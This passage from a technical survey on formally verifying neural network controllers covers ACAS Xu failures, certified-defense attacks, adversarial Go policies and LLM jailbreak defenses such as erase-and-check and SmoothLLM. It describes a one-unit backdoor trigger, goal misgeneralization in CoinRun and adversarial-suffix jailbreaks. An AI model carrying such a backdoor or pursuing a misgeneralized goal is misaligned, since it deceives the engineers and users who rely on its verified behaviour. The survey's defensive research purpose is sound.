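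Usually the condition holds only in part of the state space, so the engineer looks for a number c such that it holds at every state with V(s) ≤ c. A run that starts in this set of states cannot leave, because V would have to increase. The set is therefore forward invariant, and every run that starts in it approaches the target.

The target itself causes a practical difficulty. V doesn't fall there, so the strict inequality is false at s* and barely true nearby, and a verifier would need almost perfect bounds. Li, Zhong and colleagues allow a small tolerance. In their example, the verifier checks that

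V(g(s)) < 0.9·V(s) + 0.000001

wherever both coordinates of the state are between −2 and 2. This has the same form as the error recursion with L = 0.9. As long as the run stays in that square, V eventually settles near or below 0.00001, which may not be exactly 0.

### Checking a whole region with a neural network verifier

To check any of these conditions, the verifier has to show that some quantity, such as V(s) − V(g(s)), has the right sign at every state in a region. Li, Zhong and colleagues combine the policy, the formula for the environment and the function V or B into one calculation that takes a state and outputs this quantity. CROWN bounds the output with linear functions, just as it bounds a classifier's score. Because the calculation includes the whole loop, the bounds can account for how an action counteracts the state that led to it.

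If the bound for a region is too loose, α,β-CROWN splits the region into smaller boxes and tries again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The small boxes resemble the perturbation sets of local certificates, but together they cover every state in the region. The property also includes the effect of the action, whereas an ordinary local certificate requires only that the action stay nearly the same.

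The number of boxes can grow quickly with the number of state coordinates. Cutting each coordinate into 100 parts gives 10,000 boxes for two coordinates, a trillion for six and 10²⁰ for ten. The verifier splits boxes only where necessary, so it usually checks far fewer boxes than this, but controllers with many state variables are still much harder to verify.

Engineers also have to find V or B, often by training a second neural network. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes the usual loop. A training program adjusts the network until the conditions hold on a sample of states, and then a verifier checks the whole region. If the verifier finds a state where a condition fails, the program adds that state to the sample and trains again. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025)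 notes that this combination of imprecise training and exact checking works surprisingly well on many problems. The proof does not depend on the training, because the verifier checks the finished function.

Knowledge of the environment can sometimes go into a separate proof. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, describes a method called VerSAILLE that starts with a control envelope, a rule for which actions are permitted in each state. Engineers first prove in a theorem prover that any controller that follows the rule stays safe forever. They then translate the rule into a property of the network's inputs and outputs, which an ordinary verifier can check. VerSAILLE's developers demonstrated it on aircraft collision avoidance. For the cart, such a rule would be "move back from any true position of 8.5 or more". Bounds on single decisions are enough to prove safety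 here because the theorem prover has already been used to establish which decisions are safe.

### What happened with ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks show how much can go wrong without that other proof. Each network receives the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and both speeds. It recommends either no action or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The system chooses one of its 45 networks based on the last recommendation and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude.

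In 2017, the developers of the Reluplex verifier proposed ten properties, each about a single recommendation. Tran and colleagues later ran several verifiers on the third property, which requires a turn when an intruder is directly ahead. Using the exact verifiers, they found that 42 of the 45 networks satisfy it. Reluplex took almost eight hours in total, while ReluVal, a newer tool, took seven minutes.

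Bak and Tran wanted to prove that the aircraft would never reach an unsafe state, which they defined as being at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. The aircraft could start in any state that put them more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is inactive. The aircraft using the system could fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200.

They divided the unsafe states into 1,267,200 pieces and worked backward from each one. For every possible recommendation, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, then ran the networks to check whether they would have given it there. The search continued until no earlier states remained or it reached a permitted starting state.

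To make this feasible, Bak and Tran rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees before giving them to the networks. Each network then had a limited number of possible inputs, so they could run it on all the relevant ones without needing bound propagation. When they found a collision in the rounded system, they replayed it with the original networks without rounding.

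The table describes four of the failures that they confirmed this way. Speeds are in feet per second.

| Own speed | Intruder speed | What the networks recommended | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | A turn as soon as the intruder came into range | 309 feet |
| 114 | 1,100 | A turn back into the intruder's path | 254 feet |
| 964 | 1,198 | A right turn, continued through the last few seconds | 498.5 feet |
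| 111 | 390 | A switch from weak left to strong right shortly before the end | Under 500 feet |

In the first encounter, the networks ordered a turn at once, as one might expect a good input-output property to require, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear in the remaining 56 seconds. Bak and Tran suggest that the system may need a longer range. In the second encounter, the aircraft would not have collided without the system. They point out that the usual measure of success compares the number of collisions with and without the system, so a system can score well while causing some collisions.

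In the fourth encounter, the recommendation switched at the moment the intruder crossed from one side to the other behind the aircraft. The networks receive the direction to the intruder as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, so the angle jumps from one end of this range to the other during such a crossing, although the actual positions barely change. Bak and Tran think the jump probably caused the near collision. A certificate for a small change in the angle would not have covered this jump, since the two inputs are almost 360 degrees apart.

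Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe when they used finer rounding and limited speeds to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. When they lowered the minimum speed to 950 feet per second, collisions reappeared. The proof would apply to a real system only if that system also rounded its inputs, which they suggest as a design option. It also assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight, and it checks for collisions only once a second.

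Random testing found some failures but missed the more surprising ones. For aircraft at the same altitude, it found an average of 17 failures per 1.5 million simulated encounters. In the failures from 150 million encounters, the own aircraft flew no faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a same-altitude failure in which it flew at 882 feet per second.

### How large the verified controllers are

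Two sets of problems in the 2026 verification competition require proofs about safety or Lyapunov functions over a region of states. The first, cersyve, covers common control tasks with two to six state coordinates. Its designers describe nine tasks with two networks each, but the competition used 12 networks. Each network combines the policy, the environment and a safety function similar to B. A tool had to prove that the safety function marks no unsafe state as safe and that the system never leaves the set of states the function marks as safe.

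Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The time limits totaled about 18 minutes for the whole set. SuperSimple, a basic tool that computes bounds without splitting, found all six counterexamples but none of the proofs. The networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, so the difficulty comes more from the size of the region than from the size of the network.

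The second set, LSNC-ReLU, concerns a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) moving in a vertical plane. Its state has six coordinates, and the policy, the environment and the Lyapunov function together have 275 parameters. Each of the 80 problems covers a ring of states where V lies between two values. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, while no other tool completed any proofs. The Lyapunov condition is false somewhere in each of the 12 rings with counterexamples, so the 68 proofs do not establish stability in a region that includes any of those rings.

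Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) went further than the competition in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*. They trained a controller for a quadrotor model with ten state coordinates and proved that any two runs in a certain region approach each other at an exponential rate, which is the continuous-time equivalent of L < 1. Training and proof together took less than ten minutes, excluding a one-time compilation of the program.

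The formula for distance changes from state to state, and a neural network learns it along with the policy. This is useful because ordinary distance can grow for a while even in a stable system. If two drones are at the same height but one is rising faster, the gap between their heights will grow at first, even while the controller reduces the difference in speed. A suitable formula combines the differences in height and speed into a total that falls throughout.

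Harapanahalli and colleagues compute an interval for each entry of a 10-by-10 matrix that describes how differences between runs grow or shrink, so their proof doesn't have to divide the ten-dimensional region into boxes. Checking every combination of interval endpoints would take 2¹⁰⁰ calculations, or more than 10³⁰, but they use a theorem that gives the exact worst case from only 2¹⁰, or 1,024. That number doubles with each additional coordinate, so 30 coordinates would require about a billion calculations.

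They also had to write the condition in a form that suits bound propagation. In a one-dimensional example, bound propagation gives the interval [−5.75, 1.5] for one expression and [−5, 0] for an algebraically equal one. The condition requires that the quantity never be positive, so only the second interval proves it. The intervals differ because bound propagation treats repeated appearances of a variable as unrelated.

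For some types of system, this controller can also follow any planned path that the machine is physically able to fly, and it runs the network only twice at each moment. However, two trajectories are certain to approach each other only while they and the shortest path between them stay in the region where the contraction condition has been proved. The condition does not itself keep them there, so a full safety guarantee would also need a forward invariant set, which is a set that trajectories never leave once they are inside it.

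Finding a controller and a proof together is still difficult, even for small systems. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (November 2026) calls the task "challenging" despite the flexibility of neural networks. The systems in all these results have at most ten state coordinates, and the policies observe those coordinates or a few measurements, not camera images. Verifying an agent that acts on images would also require a formula for the image its camera produces in every state.

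### From the model to the real machine

All of these proofs are about a mathematical model of the environment. In LSNC-ReLU, the model is a neural network trained to imitate the quadrotor's equations. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes an earlier version of the problem that used the equations themselves. The new version contains only ReLU networks, so verifiers can process it more easily, but a proof of stability now applies to the trained network. Extending the proof to the equations would require a bound on the network's error, and extending it to an actual aircraft would also require a bound on the equations' error.

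Tran and colleagues found that a small change in the model can reverse a result. They studied a neural network that controls a car's speed on a highway. The car is traveling at about 30 meters per second, roughly 60 meters behind another car, when the other car suddenly brakes. For the next 5 seconds, the network has to keep a distance of at least 10 meters plus the distance the car travels in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 meters at the initial speed.

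Tran and colleagues first used a simple linear model of the two cars and found that the network was safe if the car in front started at 27 to 30 meters per second. When they added a small friction term and ran the model in continuous time, they found violations in every speed range they tested. They call this surprising and attribute it to the network having been trained on the linear model.

The friction term is less than 1 percent as large as the braking term, and over 5 seconds it changes either car's position by less than 0.6 meters. So either the original proof had little margin, or the change to continuous time also contributed. A violation here means the car came closer than the required distance, not that it crashed, but an engineer who had only the first proof would have had no warning of it.

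A proof with enough margin can tolerate some model error. Suppose the real next state differs from the model's prediction by at most m, and V differs between any two states by at most K times the distance between them. Then V exceeds its predicted value by at most Km, so it still falls wherever the model predicts a drop of more than Km. For the balancing robot with k = 0.3, we can use V(s) = |s|, which has K = 1 and drops by 0.1|s| per step in the model. If the model is off by at most 0.05 degrees per step, V falls at every tilt above 0.5 degrees. The tilt is then certain to approach 0.5 degrees or less, but the proof no longer shows that the robot becomes perfectly upright.

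The verifier has no access to the real machine, so engineers have to estimate m from measurements. The error may be larger in conditions they did not measure, such as strong wind or worn tires. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) proposes training the safety function directly on recorded runs of the system. This reduces the dependence on a model, but a finite number of recordings can at best show that a new run is unlikely to violate the safety conditions, provided it happens under the same circumstances as the recorded ones.

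## Inputs outside the certified set, and stable behavior that is wrong

The barrier and Lyapunov proofs in the last section cover every state in a region, so an agent that stays in the region never reaches an uncovered state. Local certificates cover only the neighborhoods of the inputs someone chose to certify. An engineer who bases a safety argument on these certificates has to show that the agent's real inputs fall inside those neighborhoods and that the certified actions are the right ones.

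"Real inputs" needs a definition. Izza and Marques-Silva distinguish between counting every possible input, only inputs that satisfy stated constraints, or inputs drawn from some distribution. Verifiers based on automated reasoning count every possible input, so they check all combinations of pixel values within a perturbation set, including images that no camera could take. They don't check any input outside the set, however common it is.

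### Certified sets in physical units

A radius is hard to interpret on its own. Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius of 2 could include all the other examples in a dataset or none of them. The perturbation sets in MetaRoom, one of the problem sets in the 2026 verification competition, are easier to interpret because they are described as camera movements.

MetaRoom's designers use a dense three-dimensional map of points in a room to compute the image a camera would take from any position. Two small networks sort these 32-by-56-pixel images into 20 object classes. For each problem, the designers shift or turn the virtual camera slightly and record the lowest and highest value each pixel takes. The verifier must prove that the label stays the same for every image between those limits. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled 99 of the 100 problems, with 93 proofs and 6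 counterexamples.

However, the camera movements are tiny, typically a shift of 0.00001 meters (a hundredth of a millimeter) and a turn of 0.00025 degrees. If the image spans 60 degrees, each of its 56 columns covers about 1 degree, more than 4,000 times that turn. Covering larger movements with many small certificates is impractical. Allowing shifts of up to 5 centimeters and turns of up to 1 degree, either way on each of three axes, would take about 8 × 10²¹ certificates for a single scene.

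Verifiers can also attempt to certify larger movements directly. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) does this for a network that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible. The paper treats the scene as flat, which gives a formula for how the image changes as the camera moves. The verifier certified 16 percent of test images for shifts of 10 centimeters and 1 percent for turns of 1 degree. The network was not trained for robustness, and such training might raise these percentages. Even so, 10 centimeters is a small shift for a landing aircraft, which at 70 meters per second travels that distance in about 1/700 of a second.

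*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) considers robot policies whose camera may be shifted by up to 1 millimeter along each axis and rotated by up to 1 degree about each axis. It draws these offsets at random, so its guarantee is probabilistic. The guarantee applies to similar random offsets and does not cover the worst one.

Camera movements well outside these ranges can make a policy fail much more often. In the experiments in *M-WAM* (2026), raising a robot's camera by 5 centimeters cut the success rates of existing policies by 39 to 57 percentage points. The paper's new policy lost only 6.6 points, after the researchers recomputed its depth calibration for the new camera position. A 5-centimeter shift is 5,000 times the one certified in MetaRoom, so certificates of that size would not have covered a shift this large or predicted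 the larger losses.

### Wrong answers with valid certificates

An engineer might try to avoid the coverage problem by certifying each input as it arrives and trusting the answer only if certification succeeds. Every trusted input would then lie in its own certified set, but Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed in *Breaking certified defenses* how an attacker can exploit this approach.

Ordinary attacks keep the total change to an image small. Ghiasi and colleagues' "Shadow Attack" allows a large change but penalizes features that people tend to notice, such as abrupt differences between neighboring pixels, an overall shift in color, and unequal changes to red, green and blue. The result often looks like the original photograph in slightly different light. To obtain a certificate from randomized smoothing, the attack also adjusts the image until hundreds of noisy copies receive the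 same wrong label.

On CIFAR-10, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.47 for natural images and 0.65 for attack images. The attack also worked against classifiers trained with interval bounds at a radius of 8/255. These classifiers certified the right label for about 28 percent of natural images and a wrong label for about 33 percent of attack images. On ImageNet, attack images usually had smaller certified radii than natural ones, but the experiment covered only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels.

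All of these certificates are valid. In one ImageNet example, the original photograph had a certified radius of 0.13 and the altered one 0.24. The two certified sets cannot overlap because they have different labels, so the attacker must have moved the image by at least 0.37. The original photograph's certificate correctly ruled out a successful attack within 0.13. But a user who receives only the altered image sees a wrong label with a larger radius than the right label had.

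Cullen and colleagues conclude that users can reliably act only on a missing certificate. They also want to restrict who can see certificates, because an attacker can use the radius to identify nearby changes that are not worth trying. An attack in *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) that uses this information produced minimal adversarial examples 74 percent more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10 percent.

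### Legal moves that beat superhuman Go programs

An opponent who shares an environment with an agent can make the agent fail without altering the agent's observations. The clearest case involves KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, which combines a neural network with look-ahead search. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

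In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not inspect its weights, and during games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second adversary. This one got KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then captured the whole ring. Against KataGo with the passing rule, it won all 1,048 games without search and 95.7 percent of games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is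 much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72 percent of games at 10 million visits against KataGo without the passing rule.

The adversary loses to amateur Go players. Human experts have learned its method and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo received the exact board position, so robustness to small errors in its observations would not have helped. Certifying enough positions one by one would also be impossible. The board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so a certificate for one position and every position that differs from it at a single point would cover at most 723 positions. Covering all of Go's roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions would take about 10¹⁶⁹ certificates. Many of those certificates would also be undesirable, because a single stone can change which move is best.

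The reward guarantees from policy smoothing do not apply either, because they assume that the adversary changes what the agent observes, and this adversary changes the board. Go is otherwise unusually well suited to proof, since its rules model the environment perfectly. The obstacle is the number of positions an opponent can create through skilled or merely strange play.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first was one that KataGo's developers had already begun using, which was to add positions from the ring attack to its training games. For the second, the researchers trained a network over nine rounds, alternately improving the attack and the defense. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the architecture. They then trained new adversaries against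 each defended program. The table shows some of the results, including one from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
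| Nine-round training | Ring, continued from round nine | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round training | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round training | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Most of the other attacks vary the size or location of the ring, or the stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the defended networks did not generalize from one to the next.

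The defenses did help. The nine-round network usually beat the adversaries it had trained against, and additional search almost eliminated its losses to the separately trained adversary. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, so they think that training on enough different attacks might eventually work. In their experiments, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that might reduce the computation needed to find attacks because it searches for situations in which an agent fails instead of training an adversary. Such a search can find more failures to train on, but it cannot prove that none remain.

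### Richer sets and the generator that defines them

One response to the coverage problem for images is to certify changes like those that occur in the world. Moving an image sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel at an edge white. That is a change of 1 under the ℓ∞ norm, about 32 times the radius of 8/255 used in certified training, even though the image looks almost the same.

Randomized smoothing can handle such shifts by adding noise to the image's position instead of its pixels. Shifting by a and then by b is the same as shifting by a + b, so the usual formula applies to the shift. If the position noise has a standard deviation of 10 pixels and the top label appears at least 98 percent of the time, the certificate covers shifts of up to about 20 pixels. A shift has only two coordinates, so the method avoids the penalty for high-dimensional images. *TSS* (2020) extends the approach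 to combinations of shifts, blur, brightness and contrast.

*GSmooth* (2022) reports 82.2 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for shifts of up to 20 pixels. But the images are only 32 pixels wide, so the software must fill in much of the shifted picture, and the fill method can affect robustness. In tests of camera rotation, *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* found better robustness when the padding repeated parts of the image than when it added a stark border. A real camera would instead reveal new parts of the scene.

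Many changes, such as bad weather, different handwriting or a rephrased sentence, have no simple formula. Researchers can train a second network, called a generator, to produce them. Let G be the generator and Z a set of permitted settings for it. The certificate then states that

for all z in Z, the output f(G(z)) satisfies ψ.

The competition includes several problems of this kind. In one set, the generator slants handwritten digits, and the verifier has to prove that a classifier still recognizes them. Six tools settled all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other 8.

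Another set concerns an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. The generator receives the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that represent other changes in the surroundings. It produces an image for the steering network. Together, the two networks have only four inputs, so the verifier does not have to treat every pixel as a separate variable. Nine tools settled all 60 problems, proving in 59 of them that the steering command stays close to a simple linear formula. Engineers could use such a formula when calculating where the aircraft can go, so a generator helps with the lack of a camera model noted in the last section.

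The proof applies to a real image only if the generator can produce that image from a setting in Z. A generator with four inputs produces at most a four-dimensional surface in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a real photograph with any sensor noise almost certainly lies off it. To cover real images, the engineer could prove that the controller tolerates an additional change of size η around every generated image, and then show that every real image is within η of a generated one. The first step faces the usual limits on pixel certificates, and the second requires evidence about cameras and taxiways that a verifier does not have.

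Checking the generator with a second network leaves open whether the second network is correct. In another competition set, a generator draws an image for a stated distance, and a second network estimates the distance from that image. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the stated distance. Of 21 problems, the two best tools proved 8 and refuted 12. In each refuted case, the estimate can differ from the stated distance by more than the permitted amount, but the counterexample does not show which network is wrong.

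### When a large radius forces a wrong answer

Making a perturbation set larger can also make the certified behavior wrong. Suppose x is a picture of a 3, and x′, a picture within distance ε of x, shows a 5. If a classifier correctly labels x and has a certificate of radius ε there, it must also label x′ as a 3, so the certificate guarantees a mistake. For the cart, certifying "forward" at a reading of 7 with a radius of 2.5 would mean that the cart also moves forward at a reading of 9.4. If that reading is accurate, the cart hits the wall.

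*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) tests this on a classifier of handwritten digits with 87 percent certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so this is a very large radius. At 0.5, no two images with different labels could both be certified, because a uniformly gray image lies within 0.5 of both and can have only one label. At 0.4, an attacker can raise a black background to 0.4 and lower white strokes to 0.6, which leaves a fifth of the original contrast.

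For each of 100 digits, the researchers' program found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within the permitted radius. The researchers then asked people what the altered images showed. People changed their answer for 37 percent of the images altered by the program and 88 percent of those altered by hand. The classifier's labels matched the human ones for 60 percent of the program's images and 12 percent of the handmade ones, and the latter is close to the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

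A smaller radius avoids these mistakes but leaves others. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch in which a pineapple replaces the bird, at an ℓ₂ distance of 19 from the original. Random noise of the same size leaves the bird easy to recognize. To protect the classifier against this noise, the radius would have to exceed 19, which would also require the classifier to call the pineapple a goldfinch.

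A better measure of distance could solve this if it placed every image closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. Finding such a measure is at least as hard as solving the original task, because anyone who had it could label every image perfectly by comparing the image with one example of each class.

This conflict currently matters more for digits than for photographs. The smoothing certificates for ImageNet described earlier had a radius of 0.5, far below the distance to the pineapple. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even classifiers trained for robustness at radii below 0.1 did worse on their altered digits than ordinary classifiers.

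### An agent that reliably pursues the wrong goal

A policy can also be stable because it has learned the wrong goal. CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, and collecting the coin is its only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end. The agent was still good at getting past obstacles, so the failure was not simply a loss of skill.

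*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept running to the right after passing it, so it probably collected most coins because they happened to lie along its route.

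In the training levels, "get the coin" and "run to the right" require almost the same actions. A certificate around a training image shows that the agent will keep running right if the pixels change slightly, which is consistent with either goal. An agent that ignores the coin may even be easier to certify, because changes to the coin's appearance do not affect its actions. The always-forward cart is the extreme case of this. A reward certificate based on the training levels would have the same weakness, because it could correctly guarantee a high chance of collecting the coin in those levels while giving no information about levels where the coin is somewhere else.

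The reward itself was correct, since the agent earned it only by collecting the coin. More varied training largely solves the problem in this game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coins were spread over the last 20 percent of each training level, the agent learned to find them anywhere. But someone has to realize that the coin's position matters. Verification has the same limitation, because it could expose the wrong goal only if an engineer specified that the agent must collect the coin and included levels with the coin in other places.

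### Harmful behavior on rare inputs

Consider a hypothetical policy that acts safely on every ordinary input but dangerously when a particular pattern appears. One additional unit in a network is enough to create it. Let the pixels xᵢ range from 0 to 1, let the pattern t consist of black and white pixels, and define

u = ReLU(1 − Σ|xᵢ − tᵢ|).

Since each tᵢ is 0 or 1, |xᵢ − tᵢ| is either xᵢ or 1 − xᵢ, so u is an ordinary ReLU unit. Its output is 0 unless the image differs from the pattern by a total of less than 1. If u feeds into the score for a dangerous action with a large enough weight, an image that matches the pattern triggers that action. The policy is unchanged on every image where u is 0, so adding u does not affect the validity of any certificate whose perturbation set contains only such images.

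The certificates could be completely true for this backdoor, unlike for the ones described earlier, which exploited rounding and so made the certificates false for the running program. Cullen and colleagues list backdoors among the attacks that the usual certificates do not address. Random testing would probably miss this backdoor too. If the pattern appears once in a billion inputs, a million tests have a 0.1 percent chance of including it.

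A proof over the whole input region would expose the dangerous action, because the region includes the pattern. Such proofs are already possible for small controllers with a few state variables, but not for an agent that acts on images. KataGo's weakness is similar in effect, although nobody put it there deliberately. The program plays superbly in ordinary games but blunders in positions that normal opponents rarely create.

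### The case for using certificates anyway

These failures don't make a certificate false, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge about their own attack. A certificate rules out every failure that a bounded change to a given input could cause, including failures that no existing attack can find. Its defenders can fairly say it was never meant to specify which label or action is correct. An engineer who needs that specification has to get it elsewhere, whether or not the network has certificates.

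Cullen and colleagues accept that even incomplete protection has some value, but they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other safeguards. It is unclear how often this happens, and they call for research on how users understand these claims. The risk is a good reason to state exactly what each certificate covers, but it does not make certificates less useful within a larger safety argument, such as the one for the cart that turns back at 8.

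## Certificates for language models that act as agents

The perturbation sets so far have been ranges of numbers, such as pixel values, sensor readings or camera positions. A language model reads text, which for an agent includes web pages, the output of programs it runs, and notes it wrote earlier. A certificate for such an agent has to cover a set of texts. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) describes finding a useful definition of "nearby text" as an open problem.

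### Why distance fits text badly

A language model reads tokens from a fixed list, so the smallest possible change to its input adds, removes or replaces a whole token. The number of such edits between two inputs gives a distance, but it is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, study chatbots that must admit to being machines when a user asks. "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" have the same meaning but almost entirely different words. "Are you a chump?" differs from the first question by one word but means something else. A radius of one edit around the first question includes this insult, and a radius large enough to reach the second question includes a huge number of unrelated sentences.

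Researchers can also measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words or sentences. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have embeddings close together, and verifiers can handle balls and boxes of embeddings as easily as those of pixels. But almost every point in such a ball doesn't correspond to any sentence, a mismatch that Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap. Because of this gap, a proof can cover infinitely many points but only one real sentence, the one at the center.

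### Substitutions, erasures and random edits

In one early kind of text certificate, each word has a list of permitted substitutes. If a 20-word film review has four synonyms for every word, it has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. The verifier draws a box around the embeddings of each word and its synonyms, then bounds the classifier's output over all the boxes to prove that no combination of substitutions changes the label. As with images, the classifier usually needs certified training, which lowers its accuracy, and the bounds loosen as the network gets deeper. The proof does not cover a reordered sentence or an added "not".

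Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, deals with attackers who add text to a harmful request so that a safety filter misses it. If the attacker can append up to d tokens, the method runs the filter on the full prompt and on each version with 1 to d tokens removed from the end. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these. One of them is the original request, so if the filter flags that request by itself, the method also rejects it with any suffix of up to d tokens. As with randomized smoothing, the proof needs no information about the filter's network.

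With d = 20, the filter has to run 21 times. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number grows much faster. A 30-token prompt with up to three inserted tokens has 4,526 versions to check. More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless texts, and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 19 percent of harmless prompts. The guarantee also does not cover rephrased requests, because erasing tokens cannot recover the original.

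SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues also presented in 2023, makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes some characters in each. It runs the language model on every copy, takes a majority vote on whether the attack succeeded, and returns a response that agrees with the vote. Its guarantee assumes that the attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it always fails once at least k characters of the attacker's text change. If each copy has an 80 percent chance of changing at least k of those characters, a majority vote over 11 copies defeats the attack with probability 98.8 percent.

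*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this assumption by allowing the attack to survive k changes with probability up to ε. In the example, an ε of 0.3 lowers each copy's chance of defeating the attack from 80 to 56 percent, and the majority's chance from 98.8 to 66 percent. So the strength of the guarantee depends heavily on ε, which someone has to estimate from known attacks.

This makes SmoothLLM's guarantee a weaker kind than that of ordinary randomized smoothing, which holds for every classifier and every perturbation within the radius. An attack that works through its meaning may still succeed with many misspellings. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* also cites a separate threat, manipulation spread over several turns of conversation, which raised attack success by up to 32 percentage points. SmoothLLM must run the language model once for each copy of the prompt, and the altered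 characters can make the model's answers worse.

### How much text a certified box contains

Casadio and colleagues try to close the embedding gap by building boxes from sentences. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A small network with 128 hidden units then classifies the sentence, for example by whether the user is asking if the chatbot is a machine. The verifier has to prove that the network gives every point in a box the right label.

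They used two datasets, one of questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and one of medical queries. To see how much text the boxes contained, they generated variants of the sentences with misspellings, missing or repeated words, changed tenses and similar edits. The table compares several kinds of box for a network without robust training, checked with an incomplete verifier called ERAN. "Inside" is the share of variants that fall in at least one box, whether or not the verifier could prove anything about that box.

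| Boxes | Robot questions: proved | Robot questions: inside | Medical: proved | Medical: inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.005 around each sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Radius 0.05 around each sentence | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Fitted to word-level edits of each sentence | 1.80% | 47.67% | – | – |
| Fitted to rewritten versions of each sentence | – | – | 50.09% | 28.74% |
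| One large box, trimmed to exclude other topics | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

The smallest boxes are easy to certify but contain almost no new text, only 10 of 11,209 medical variants, so reporting only the 97.86 percent would be misleading. The fitted boxes are an improvement. Those for robot questions contain nearly half of the variants, even though they fill less than one part in 10²² of the region that the training sentences span. With robust training and a complete verifier, the proved share of these boxes rose to 45 percent.

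In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues added rephrasings by Vicuna, a language model. At best, the proved boxes contained 21.65 percent of the robot-question variants and 70.6 percent of the medical ones. They would probably contain a smaller share of new text. The variants counted seem to be the ones used to build the boxes, since the totals match, and a box always contains the points it was built around. That would explain why the figures are so close to the shares of boxes proved, 21.89 and 73.47 percent. All the variants were machine-made, so the share of real users' questions inside the boxes is unknown.

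Some variants change the meaning of the original sentence. Vicuna turned a message asking whether the chatbot was human into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" A certificate for a box around both sentences would guarantee the wrong label for the second. Two people checked a sample of Vicuna's rephrased robot questions. One judged the label still correct for 78 percent of them, and the other for 70 percent. However, sentences from the wrong class rarely fell inside a proved box by accident. When the researchers tested variants of other sentences, at most 3 of 3,400 boxes contained one from the wrong class.

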